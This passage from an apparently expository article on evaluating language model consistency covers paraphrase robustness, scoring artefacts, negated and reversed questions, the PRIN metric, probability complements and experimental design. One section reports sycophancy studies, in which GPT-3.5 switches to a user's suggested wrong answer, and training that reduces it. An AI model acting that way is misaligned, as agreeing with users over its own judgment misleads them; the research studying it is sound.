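Romanou and colleagues applied 15 changes to six sets of multiple-choice questions, so their results show how paraphrasing compares with other changes. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for the most damaging change of each type.

| Model | Word-level noise | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
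| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing lowered most models' scores by less than a point, while word-level noise lowered every model's score by more than six. The size of this gap depends partly on how much noise was added, since the typo program had a 50% chance of altering each word, far more than most people mistype. The noise group also contained six changes, compared with three in the paraphrase group, so it had more chances to produce a bad result.

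GPT-5 is the exception, losing between 4.6 and 5.7 points on each of three kinds of paraphrase. One kind changed the vocabulary, one changed the sentence structure, and one left the change up to the rewriting model. Claude Opus 4.5 lost almost nothing on the same paraphrases, so faulty paraphrases alone can't explain GPT-5's loss. The average loss is uncertain, ranging from roughly 1 to 12 points depending on which question sets are included, and the result applies only to GPT-5's minimal reasoning setting.

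Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better on paraphrased questions than on the originals. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that its standardised language may have made the questions easier. If so, tests with machine-written paraphrases will underestimate the effect of people's more varied wording.

The table shows only changes in accuracy, in which gains and losses can cancel. To capture changes on individual questions, Romanou and colleagues split the variance of correctness into two parts. If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

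Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The first part is large if the model always gets some questions right and others wrong, and the second is large if its answer to the same question switches between right and wrong as the prompt changes. In the five-question example, the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the average variance within a question is 0.112, or 47% of the total.

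In *Brittlebench*, the within-question share was about half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. These figures cover all 15 changes, so they don't show the effect of paraphrasing alone. They are also upper bounds on the effect of changing the prompt, because the team ran each prompt only once and the figures include any variation that repeating the same prompt would have produced.

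### How scoring can exaggerate the problem

Some of the apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from how testers score the answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six sets of questions, with 12 prompt templates for each set. The multiple-choice templates varied the instructions, the option labels and the requested form of the reply, but not the question. By the definition above, these are mainly changes of answer format, not paraphrases.

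On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The scoring program compared the probabilities of the answer options without using the model's full reply. This method can fail if a template asks for a reply such as "I have chosen option B", because the most probable next token is then "I", not a letter. When the researchers had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compare the full replies with the correct answers, the standard deviation fell to 0.005.

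Rigid scoring can also mark down correct free-text answers. A program that counts matching words gives "Fifty years" only half marks if the expected answer is "50 years". But rules can work well if they recognise equivalent answers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a program that simplified expressions before comparing them measured about as little variation as the judge model did.

The same problem may affect results based on probabilities. Chatterjee and colleagues found that changing the template of multiple-choice questions had a larger effect than paraphrasing them for all eight models they tested. For Llama-3-8B, the index was 1.11 for templates and 0.11 for paraphrases. But a template that requires a different form of reply makes the old reply improbable even if the model still chooses the same option. On open-ended requests, which have no option format to change, paraphrasing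 had the largest effect for six of the eight models.

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. Their evidence supports this well for the average scores they examined, but less well for answers to individual questions. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and on 100 of them, whether it is right under each template is as random as a coin toss. The standard deviation of its accuracy across templates would be √(100 × 0.25) / 1,000 = 0.005, the same as Gemma-2's with the judge model. Yet nearly all of those 100 questions would switch between right and wrong at least once in 12 templates.

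Hua and colleagues found instability of this kind even when people marked the answers. For each question set, three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The result was the same under every template for 88% of the questions from SimpleQA, 86% from ARC-Challenge and 52% from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model therefore answered nearly half the GPQA questions correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. A single differing result is enough to put a question in that group, so the model may still have been fairly consistent on many of them.

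Scoring rules are less likely to explain the results of Faghih and colleagues, who kept the rules the same across paraphrases and, on factual questions, accepted a label only if at least three of four judge models agreed on it.

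## Incompatible answers to logically reversed prompts

To test a model with a reversed question, a tester has to work out which second answer would be consistent with the first. That depends on how the tester reversed the question. Four methods are common:

| Method | Original | Reversal | Consistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the incorrect options | "Which options are correct?" | "Which options are incorrect?" | Two lists that share no option and together cover all of them |
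| Adding "not" | "Is the ground wet?" | "Is the ground not wet?" | "Yes" to one and "no" to the other |
| Using an opposite word | "Which city is larger?" | "Which city is smaller?" | One city, then the other |
| Asking about the exact alternative | "How likely is it that the switch is on?" | "How likely is it that the switch is off?" | Probabilities that sum to one |

Adding "not" to an open question gives a weaker test than adding it to a yes/no question. Any city other than Madrid is an acceptable answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?", so a model contradicts itself only if it answers "Madrid" to both this question and the original. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* creates such questions by inserting "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". It counts only cases where the model answered the original question correctly, so repeating the answer is always an error.

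Some studies that reverse a question using opposite words compare only the accuracy on the two versions. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) found that models tended to do worse when asked for the smaller of two things than for the larger. The gap was smaller for larger models and negligible for Qwen3-32B. Even a model with no gap could contradict itself, though, because it may get the two questions wrong for different pairs.

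A tester can also swap the two things being compared and keep the rest of the question the same. The answer should then reverse, because if A happened before B, B happened after A. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) traces some contradictions on such questions to models' tendency to answer "before" more often than "after". In other cases the model worked out how B relates to A, then switched the names in its final answer without switching the relation.

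### Faulty reversals

A reversal is exact only if one of the two statements must be true and the other false. Many everyday opposites aren't exact because both can be false. "The city is large" and "The city is small" can't both be true, but both are false of a medium-sized city, so a model that rejects both is consistent.

*CAPE* (2025), a framework for giving personality tests to language models, treats 73 pairs of statements as opposites. One pair is "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say". A model passes only if its two ratings fall on opposite sides of 2.5. Models gave similar ratings to statements with similar meanings but struggled with these opposites. However, someone could agree with both statements about trust if they are wary of people's motives but still believe most of what they say. Some of the recorded failures may therefore be reasonable answers.

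The position of "not" can also leave a middle ground where neither statement is true. The reverse of "It is probable that Savir will be at the party" is "It is not probable that Savir will be at the party". Moving the "not" gives "It is probable that Savir will not be at the party", which is a stronger claim. If the chance that he will be there is exactly even, both "probable" statements are false.

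Even an exact reversal can be misread if it sounds like an invitation to agree. Literally, answering "yes" to "Is it not probable that Savir will be at the party?" means that it isn't probable. But people often ask such questions when they expect agreement, in which case "yes" means that it is probable. "Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" is clumsier but has only one reading.

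Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on both forms and several others. Their 14,320 prompts state one or more premises, such as "Savir must be at the party", and ask whether a conclusion holds. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could and read the first word of the reply. Without negation, all five forms of the question scored between 67.6% and 71.4%. With negation, the scores were lower and varied much more:

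| Negated form | Accuracy across 29 models |
|---|---|
| "Is it false that...?" | 58.4% |
| "Is it not probable that...?" | 56.5% |
| "Is it incorrect that...?" | 56.0% |
| "Is it invalid to conclude that...?" | 48.8% |
| "Does it not follow that...?" | 29.2% |

Accuracy on "Is it not probable that...?" questions was almost as high as on "Is it false that...?" questions, but on "Does it not follow that...?" questions it was far below the 50% expected from random answers. To test whether the word "not" was responsible, Hasan and colleagues compared "incorrect" and "invalid" with "not correct" and "not valid" in otherwise identical questions. Accuracy was 52.3% with the single words and 33.6% with "not".

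Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5% in this comparison, while its share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. A confused model answering at random would score about 50%, so a score of 17.5% suggests that the model usually took "Is it not correct that...?" as a request for agreement. On that reading, about 82% of its answers would be right. A tester who scored answers by the literal reading would record many contradictions, most of which might come from the ambiguous question.

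A fixed preference for one answer causes contradictions even when the question is clear. Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to nearly everything. When the conclusion followed from the premises, the model was right on 99.7% of plain questions and 16.0% of negated ones, so it must have contradicted itself on at least 83.7% of these pairs. Its overall accuracy of 54.8% does not reflect this bias. Hasan and colleagues therefore calculate accuracy separately for questions whose right answer is "yes" and those whose right answer is "no", and report the lower of the two. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50% on this measure.

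### How PRIN compares two lists

Asking for the correct and the incorrect options avoids the yes/no preference, but it requires a way to compare two lists. Ahn and Yin take the options that the model didn't list as incorrect and treat them as a second list of correct ones. If A is the set of all options, D the direct answer and R the reverse answer, then

PRIN = 1 − F1(D, A \ R)

where A \ R means the options in A that are not in R. F1 measures the overlap between two sets:

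F1(D, K) = 2 |D ∩ K| / (|D| + |K|)

Here |D| is the number of options in D, and |D ∩ K| is the number that D and K share. F1 is one if the sets are identical and zero if they share nothing, so a PRIN score of zero means perfect consistency.

In the integer example, GPT-4 lists C, D and E as incorrect, which leaves A and B. Its direct answer, C, is not among them, so the overlap is zero and PRIN is 1. The table shows the results for other reverse answers when the direct answer is C.

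| Listed as incorrect | Not listed as incorrect | PRIN | Is C on both lists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D, E | C | 0 | No |
| A, D, E | B, C | 0.33 | No |
| D, E | A, B, C | 0.50 | No |
| E | A, B, C, D | 0.60 | No |
| None | A, B, C, D, E | 0.67 | No |
| C, D, E | A, B | 1 | Yes |

Only the last row contains a contradiction in the ordinary sense. When the model gives D and E as the reverse answer, its list is incomplete but doesn't conflict with C being correct. PRIN is still 0.5, because F1 is 2 × 1 / (1 + 3).

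Ahn and Yin deliberately count missing options. They considered measuring the overlap between D and R directly, but a model that listed only two of the four incorrect options would then appear perfectly consistent. The objection is reasonable, but their score combines two faults. Counting the options on both lists separately from the options on neither would distinguish them.

Blank answers also raise the score. If the model gives no usable answer to either prompt, D is empty and overlaps with nothing, so PRIN is 1. Ahn and Yin regard this as an advantage over their other two measures, which score repeated blanks as consistent. But a model can therefore get the worst possible score by ignoring the required format, without contradicting itself.

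### Six models compared with guessing

Ahn and Yin tested GPT-4 and five open models on three sets of questions. MATH has 5,000 mathematics problems without answer options, so the researchers had GPT-4 solve each one repeatedly until it had produced five different answers. MathQA has 2,985 problems with five options each. EquInfer has 1,049 questions that ask which of four equations belongs in a passage from a scientific paper. The table gives PRIN scores multiplied by 100.

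| Model | MATH | MathQA | EquInfer | Mean | Improvement on guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 38.7 | 38.6 | 42.7 | 40.0 | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58.4 | 51.3 | 70.8 | 60.2 | 23% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 67.8 | 63.6 | 74.8 | 68.7 | 12% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 61.2 | 76.6 | 72.9 | 7% |
| Falcon-40B | 71.8 | 68.7 | 83.4 | 74.6 | 5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 74.1 | 84.1 | 80.5 | 79.6 | −2% |
| *Guessing* | *80* | *80* | *75* | *78.3* | *0%* |

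The last row and the last column are calculated from Ahn and Yin's formula and are not results they reported. Suppose a model picks one option at random as correct. When asked for the incorrect options, it again picks one at random and lists the others. With five options, the two picks match one time in five. PRIN is 0 when they match and 1 when they don't, so it averages 0.8, or 0.75 with four options. The last column shows how far each model's mean has moved from guessing towards perfect consistency. Richardson and colleagues make the same kind of correction to their logical scores, because a model can easily satisfy some formulas by chance.

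By this measure, GPT-4 was about halfway between guessing and perfect consistency, while Llama-3-8B was no more consistent than a model that guesses. But Llama-3-8B wasn't necessarily guessing. A model would score 100 if it overlooked the "in" in "incorrect" and gave the same answer to both prompts, or if it returned only blanks. Llama-3-8B could reach 80 by mixing these failures with some consistent answers.

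The guessing level also depends on how the model guesses. If it picks just one option at random as correct and then just one at random as incorrect, it picks the same option both times in a fifth of cases and scores 100. Otherwise it scores 60, as in the fourth row of the earlier table, so the average is 68. A model that never contradicted itself but always picked only one option as incorrect would score 60, almost the same as Qwen2.5-72B's mean.

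But some scores are too high for incomplete lists to explain. With five options, a model can score at most 67 on a question if it gives a direct answer and repeats none of it in the reverse list. Llama-3-8B averaged 84 on MathQA, so it must have contradicted itself or given no usable direct answer on more than half of the questions. GPT-4's scores are all low enough that incomplete lists could account for them. The integer example shows that GPT-4 did contradict itself, but the published averages don't show how often.

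For GPT-4, Ahn and Yin also grouped the MATH problems by number of options, from two to five, and found that PRIN tended to rise with the number of options. Some increase is likely even if longer lists are no harder for the model, because the guessing level rises from 50 with two options to 80 with five, and the highest score possible from omissions alone rises from 33 to 67.

### Questions with two options

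Giving the model only two options and requiring it to choose one avoids the problem of incomplete lists. Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023) used this design in *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, before Ahn and Yin introduced PRIN. They took 500 questions from each of four sets on common sense and science, and removed all but one of the wrong options. They then asked for the correct option in one prompt and the incorrect option in another, with ten worked examples in each. A consistent model would choose different options in the two prompts, and random choices would be inconsistent half the time.

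When GPT-3.5 answered directly, its answers were inconsistent on 13% to 28% of the questions, depending on the question set. When given the same direct prompt again, it changed its answer less than 3% of the time. Smaller models often scored below 50% when asked for the incorrect option, which suggests they were choosing the correct one instead.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably reduce inconsistency. It lowered GPT-3.5's inconsistency on two of the four sets, most clearly on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, where it fell from 28% to 19%. On the same set, Falcon-180B's inconsistency rose from 10% to 23%. The worked examples may be partly responsible, because Balepur and colleagues wrote them so that the reasoning about one option never mentioned whether the other was right. This ruled out the easiest way to be consistent, which is to find the correct answer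 and then name the other one.

They left out mathematics because such separate reasoning is often impossible there. If the question is "What is 2 + 2 × 2?" and the options are 4 and 6, it's hard to explain why 4 is wrong without working out that the answer is 6. Ahn and Yin's questions are mostly mathematical, so a model that solved them properly would have the information needed for both lists.

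### Two remedies

Ahn and Yin found two ways to lower GPT-4's PRIN score on the MATH problems. The first was to show the model the chain of reasoning that led to each of the five candidate answers. The second was to add a sentence to the reverse prompt explaining that "incorrect options" are "simply the options different from the correct ones".

The second remedy tells the model how to make its lists complementary, so it might work by making the reverse list more complete without removing many contradictions. PRIN can't distinguish these two effects. The researchers tried the remedies on only one model and one set of questions, so it is unclear whether they would help the weaker models, for which blank answers were a large part of the problem.

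Combining the two prompts can also improve accuracy. Ahn and Yin had models select an answer only if both prompts indicated that it was correct. On MathQA, this gave GPT-4 an accuracy of 82.0%, compared with 79.5% for a majority vote over repeated answers. For Llama-3-8B, the difference was less than one percentage point on all three datasets.

### Newer models

All six models in the PRIN table date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones do much better on simple negation. In April 2026, Gu and Chen tested five models on 350 yes/no questions and their negations. With default settings, the share of pairs in which both answers were right ranged from 94.6% for GPT-5.4-mini to 99.1% for o4-mini. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 96.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 both scored 98.6%.

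GPT-5.4's score fell to 92.3% with high reasoning effort, but that doesn't necessarily mean it contradicted itself more. On 50 sets of questions about words such as "all" and "some", it wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 24 of the original questions and 26 of the negated ones. If a question can't be determined, neither can its negation, so a model that wrongly gives this answer to both is still consistent.

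The results are much worse for open questions with an added "not". In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 39.7%. These questions are harder in some ways, since the model has to produce a different answer instead of switching between "yes" and "no". They are also odd, so a model might treat the "not" in "What is not the capital of Spain?" as a mistake and answer "What is the capital of Spain?" instead.

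Neither study had models list correct and incorrect options, so the results can't be converted into PRIN scores. They do show that how well current models handle reversals depends on the type of reversal.

### Probabilities that should sum to one

A tester can also ask how likely a claim is, then ask in a separate conversation how likely its exact opposite is. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, call the gap between the sum of the two answers and one the complement discrepancy. If the model gives the claim a probability of q₀ and its opposite q₁, the signed discrepancy is

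δ = q₀ + q₁ − 1

and the absolute discrepancy is |δ|. Answers of 0.7 and 0.5 give a signed discrepancy of +0.2, meaning that the model has assigned too much probability in total. Answers of 0.3 and 0.5 give −0.2. The absolute discrepancy is 0.2 in both cases.

The size of the discrepancy can be interpreted as a gambler's guaranteed profit. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) treats a model's probabilities as prices for bets and calculates how much a gambler could win from the model whatever happens. If the model gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and its opposite 0.5, the gambler can sell it half a bet on each for a total of 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. Exactly one of the two will turn out true, so the gambler pays out 0.50 and keeps 0.10. For a single claim and its opposite, the guaranteed profit per unit staked is always |δ| / 2. The paper applies its measure to larger groups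 of overlapping events, so its published profits also reflect other kinds of inconsistency.

Signed discrepancies show the direction of the error, but positive and negative values cancel in an average. If a model's answers sum to 1.3 on one claim and 0.7 on another, the mean signed discrepancy is zero although both pairs are inconsistent. To avoid this, a tester has to take the absolute value of each pair's discrepancy before averaging. Imel and Qi found almost complete cancellation when they asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, about real claims that fact-checkers had refuted: the mean signed discrepancy was 0.02, while the mean absolute discrepancy was 0.29. For claims that fact-checkers had supported, the two figures were 0.35 and 0.36, so nearly all the errors were in the same direction.

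Absolute values have their own drawback, because random variation between runs increases them. Imel and Qi give the example of a model that answers 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, both for a claim and for its opposite. Its average answer to each is 0.5, so the averages sum to one. But individual pairs of answers sum to 0.4 a quarter of the time and 1.6 another quarter, so the mean absolute discrepancy is 0.3. To exclude this variation, a tester should average many answers to each question before calculating the discrepancy.

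The measure is valid only if the two claims are exact opposites. Imel and Qi acknowledge that some of their negated real claims differ from the originals in tense or in how certain they sound. They therefore also built 24 artificial situations with exactly two possible outcomes, both of which could be described without the word "not", such as a switch that is either on or off. They used a program to check that one outcome always had to occur. The rest of the prompt must also match the reversed claim. Their models play members of a group who see one another's estimates, so an estimate of 0.8 that the switch is on must become 0.2 when the question is whether it is off.

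The probabilities must also be the model's estimates that the claims are true, not its probabilities for the next word. In an example from Richardson and colleagues, a small model gives "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 as the next word after "A computer is not an" and about 0.00003 after "A computer is an". These don't need to sum to one, because many other words could follow either phrase.

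## What would show that one kind is a special case of another

Two wordings of a question might get conflicting answers only because the model's answers vary from run to run. Similarly, a question and its reverse might get conflicting answers only because reversing a question also rewords it. In both examples, one kind of inconsistency would be a special case of another, which can mean three different things.

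### Three senses of "special case"

The weakest sense is inclusion by definition, where every example of one kind also fits the definition of the other. A repeat, for instance, is a paraphrase that changes no words. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this idea to many kinds of consistency. If f(x) is the model's answer to prompt x and g is a change to the prompt, some changes should leave the answer alone:

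f(g(x)) = f(x)

This is called invariance, and it is what a paraphrase requires. Other changes should alter the answer in a corresponding way:

f(g(x)) = g′(f(x))

This is called equivariance. For a yes/no question and its reverse, g′ swaps "yes" and "no". If g′ leaves the answer unchanged, equivariance becomes invariance. By definition, then, repeats are a special case of paraphrases, and the rule for both (invariance) is a special case of the rule for reversals (equivariance).

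Statistical reduction is a stronger claim, meaning that no disagreement of one kind is left after the tester subtracts the disagreement that another kind produces. The third sense, common cause, means that a single defect in the model produces both kinds, so repairing it would reduce both.

If one kind of inconsistency is a special case of another by definition, that doesn't settle either of the stronger claims. Suppose one model answers "yes" 70% of the time whatever the wording, while another always answers "yes" to one wording and "no" to the other. The definitions apply equally to both models, but sampling explains all of the first model's paraphrase inconsistency and none of the second's. Pres and colleagues use their shared definition to argue that developers can train models for many kinds of consistency with the same tools. Those tools could work even if the failures had unrelated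 causes.

Two kinds of inconsistency can share a cause even when neither is a special case of the other. If a model gives two answers similar probabilities, its answer will vary from run to run, and a small change in wording can change which answer is more likely. The similar probabilities then contribute to both kinds of inconsistency, but the new wording still adds disagreement of its own. Conversely, reversals and paraphrases could produce equal amounts of disagreement through separate defects.

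### Disagreement beyond the baseline

For yes/no questions, a short formula separates the effect of wording from that of sampling. The derivation here is original, but it needs only elementary probability. Suppose a model says "yes" to one wording with probability p and to another with probability q, and that the runs are independent. One run of each wording will disagree with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

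Two runs of the first wording disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the second with probability 2q(1 − q). The average of these is the baseline:

p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) = p + q − p² − q²

Subtracting the baseline leaves the excess disagreement:

p² + q² − 2pq = (p − q)²

The excess is zero only if both wordings have the same chance of a "yes". These two invented cases show why the baseline matters:

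| Chance of "yes" to each wording | Disagreement between wordings | Average same-prompt disagreement | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.09 |

A study that ran each wording once would find 42% disagreement in both cases, although the wording has an effect only in the second. Even there, sampling alone would produce more than three-quarters of the disagreement.

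The same formula works for reversals. Let r be the probability of "yes" to the reversed question. Answering "no" to that question amounts to answering "yes" to the original, so 1 − r takes the place of q, and the excess is

(p + r − 1)²

This excess is the square of the complement discrepancy, calculated from how often the model says "yes" instead of the probabilities it states. If a model says "yes" to "Is the ground wet?" 90% of the time and to "Is the ground not wet?" 40% of the time, it contradicts itself in 42% of pairs of answers, and the excess is 0.3² = 0.09.

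For questions with more than two possible answers, the excess between two wordings is half the sum of the squared differences in answer probabilities, ½ Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)². A tester who asks for lists of correct and incorrect options, as Ahn and Yin did for PRIN, can apply the reversal formula to each option separately. Then p is the chance that the model lists the option as correct, and r is the chance that the model lists it as incorrect.

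The result holds only for the decoding setting used to collect the answers. Suppose the chance of a "yes" is 0.51 under one wording and 0.49 under the other. With sampling at temperature 1, the excess is 0.02², or 0.0004. Greedy decoding turns the two chances into 1 and 0, so the wordings always disagree and the excess is 1. A large excess at temperature 0 can therefore come from a very small effect of wording on a nearly tied question.

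### Repeating every prompt

To measure the baseline, a tester must run every prompt at least twice, including the paraphrases and reversals. Without repeats, the tester can mistake an effect of sampling for an effect of wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns of this confusion because 10% to 34% of the variance in its results arose within a single model. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou and Wen (2026) ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, with two prompts and five runs each, and concluded that two or three runs are enough to separate variation between problems from variation between runs.

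With few runs, however, the obvious calculation exaggerates the excess. Suppose a model says "yes" in four of five runs of one wording and in two of five runs of another. Squaring the difference between the observed shares gives (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.16. But the shares would probably have differed somewhat even if the wording had no effect. Comparing pairs of runs corrects for this. Of the 25 pairs with one run of each wording, 14 disagree, a rate of 0.56. Each wording also has ten pairs of its own runs, of which four disagree for the first wording and six for the second, an average rate of 0.50. Subtracting this from 0.56 gives a corrected excess of 0.06. Imel and Qi note the same upward bias when testers estimate the complement discrepancy from averages of repeated answers.

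The corrected estimate can be negative for a single question, even though the true excess is never negative. Testers should keep negative values when averaging over questions, because replacing them with zeros would bring back the upward bias.

A stable average score across repeats doesn't show that the baseline is low, because gains and losses on individual questions can cancel out, as they do between wordings.

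The runs must also be in separate conversations, because a model that sees related questions together can make its answers agree. Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts were more coherent when they asked about an event and its complement in the same prompt. When they asked about all 14 events in a set at once, the incoherence almost disappeared.

### Matching the size of the change

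Any excess disagreement from reversals might come from the change of words rather than the reversal of meaning. A tester can check this by comparing each reversal with a paraphrase that changes the prompt by a similar amount. For example, in "Which options are correct?", changing "correct" to "right" replaces one word, as does changing it to "incorrect". If the reversal produces more excess disagreement than the paraphrase, ordinary sensitivity to wording doesn't fully explain it, but if the amounts are the same, the reversal adds nothing measurable.

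Imel and Qi built this comparison into their experiment. Each of their claims and each opposite claim has a base sentence and a paraphrase, which gives four versions of every situation. They compare the complement discrepancy with the average change that paraphrasing causes on the two sides:

½ (|q₀ − q₀′| + |q₁ − q₁′|)

Here q₀ and q₁ are the probabilities the model states for the claim and its opposite, and the dashes mark the paraphrases. The two changes aren't perfectly matched, because reversing a claim also means reversing the other estimates in the prompt, while paraphrasing leaves all the numbers unchanged. So Imel and Qi don't assume that the two changes are equally difficult when they describe the comparison.

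Counting changed words is only a rough way to match two edits. "Appropriate" and "right" are each one word, but "appropriate" is a less common way to ask for a correct answer and may be harder for a model to interpret. It is better to test several paraphrases, from slight to drastic, and see whether any produces as much excess as the reversal.

The comparison should also use the same number of prompts on each side, because a set of ten paraphrases has more chances to include a disagreement than a single question and its reverse. Andrews and Sarkar faced a similar problem, because their measure of incoherence can only stay the same or rise as they add events. To test whether closer logical links between events made forecasts less coherent, they compared sets with equal numbers of events.

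### Adding negation without reversing the answer

Reversals often contain "not", "incorrect" or "false", so a model might fail on them because it handles negation badly. Double negation can test this, since it adds negation but keeps the answer the same. Gu and Chen test both single and double negation, and include a passive-voice version to check the effect of an ordinary change in grammar.

Some of their questions contain three negations. A series from zero to three negations gives the two explanations different predictions:

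| Negations | Right answer | Errors if negation is the problem | Errors if reversing the answer is the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same as original | Few | Few |
| 1 | Reversed | More | Many |
| 2 | Same as original | More still | Few |
| 3 | Reversed | Most | Many |

A preference for "yes" can produce a misleading result in this test. A model that always answers "yes" contradicts itself on single negations but not on double ones, so its results would match the last column of the table even though its answers don't depend on the questions. Testers can detect this by including equal numbers of true and false claims and scoring them separately.

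Double negation is also rare and harder to read than a single "not", so a model could handle ordinary negation well and still fail to combine two negations. The opposite control, a reversal with no negation word, avoids this difficulty. Imel and Qi's artificial situations provide this control, and a second version replaces the description of one outcome with an explicit negation of the other. If negation were the whole problem, the discrepancy should largely disappear when both descriptions are affirmative.

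### Comparing items instead of models

If one defect produces two kinds of inconsistency, the questions that show more of one kind should also show more of the other. Comparing the average scores of a few models is a poor test of this. Ahn and Yin compared six models, and with that few, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Models also differ in general ability and in how well they follow format instructions, and either difference could make two unrelated scores rise and fall together. Comparing hundreds of questions within one model avoids both problems.

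Scores for single questions are noisy, however, and noise hides a correlation. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(R₁R₂)

Each reliability, R, is the share of the variation in a score that is not noise. To estimate it, the tester can calculate the score twice from separate runs and see how well the two results agree. If the two scores being compared each have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 between them will appear as 0.4.

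Noise can also create a correlation where none exists. A tester would normally compare the original question with both a paraphrase and a reversal. If the original happens to get an unusual set of answers, both comparisons will show large disagreement. The tester can prevent this by running the original more often and using different runs for each comparison.

Even a genuine correlation may arise only because the same change in scores shifts an undecided model's probabilities more than a confident one's. Suppose a rewording adds one to the raw score for "yes" on every question. At temperature 1, this raises the chance of a "yes" from 0.50 to 0.73 on one question and from 0.990 to 0.996 on another. The excess disagreement is 0.053 on the first question and about 0.00004 on the second. Same-prompt disagreement is also much higher on the first, so the two kinds will be correlated across questions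 even though the rewording changed the scores equally.

That result would support indecision as a common cause, but not the claim that paraphrase inconsistency is only sampling noise. Indecision could also explain a correlation between paraphrase and reversal inconsistency, since both would be larger on undecided questions. A tester looking for a more specific shared defect should compare questions whose answers vary by similar amounts when the same prompt is repeated.

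### Seeing whether a remedy carries over

A tester can also reduce one kind of inconsistency and measure the other. Fluri and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it was unclear whether improving consistency under negation would improve or worsen consistency under paraphrase. They asked the model to restate each question in a standard form before answering, so that all paraphrases of a question would become identical. This brought no clear improvement, partly because the model did not always restate the paraphrases in the same way.

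*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees et al., 2024) reports a clearer test with a different kind of inconsistency, sycophancy. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user, which makes it change its answer when the user suggests one. The researchers recorded GPT-3.5's reasoning on questions without any suggestion, then trained it to give the same reasoning when a user suggested a randomly chosen answer. A control model received similar training without the suggestions.

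Before training, suggesting a wrong answer made GPT-3.5 choose it 23 percentage points more often. After training, the increase was 3 points, compared with 16 for the control. The training also reduced the effect of eight influences it had not included, such as irrelevant facts and misleading worked examples. Their average effect fell from 43 to 27 points, compared with 38 for the control.

But the training did not make the model more consistent under paraphrase. Chua and colleagues used GPT-4 to write ten paraphrases of each of 600 questions, checked them by hand, and took one greedy answer to each paraphrase. The average entropy of the answers was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits afterwards, the same as for the control. GPT-4's average was 0.76 bits, so there was room for improvement.

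Pres and colleagues classify both sycophancy and paraphrase inconsistency as failures of invariance, yet a remedy for sycophancy left paraphrase inconsistency unchanged. This is good evidence that two failures can fit the same definition and still need different remedies. It is weaker evidence against a common cause, because the training may have taught the model to ignore added text, which a paraphrase doesn't contain, without repairing a deeper defect behind both failures. Chua and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why their training barely reduced the effect of swapping the order of two options.

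A fix for one kind of inconsistency can also reduce another kind without showing that either is a special case of the other. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built a system that asks a model for the probability of an event and of its opposite, then adjusts the two forecasts to agree. When asked about the opposite event, the system negates the question again and gets a question very close to the original. The fix for negation therefore also combines answers to near-paraphrases, and might improve paraphrase consistency for that reason alone.

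Combining several answers also reduces random variation, which can lower every measure of inconsistency. To control for this, Imel and Qi averaged two answers to the same prompt instead of combining the answers to a claim and its opposite. But they used greedy decoding, so the two answers were always identical and averaging them changed nothing. The control would be more informative with sampling.

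Accuracy needs checking as well. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster giving every event a 50% chance passes both the negation and paraphrase checks. A fix that moves all answers towards 50% would appear to solve both problems while making the forecasts useless.

### One crossed design

A single experiment can supply most of these comparisons if it tests every item with every wording and both polarities (the original question and its reverse), and repeats each prompt several times. With 300 yes/no items, four wordings, two polarities and five runs, the experiment needs 12,000 answers per model. Half the claims should be true and half false. The design also needs a smaller set of double negations and reversals without negation words.

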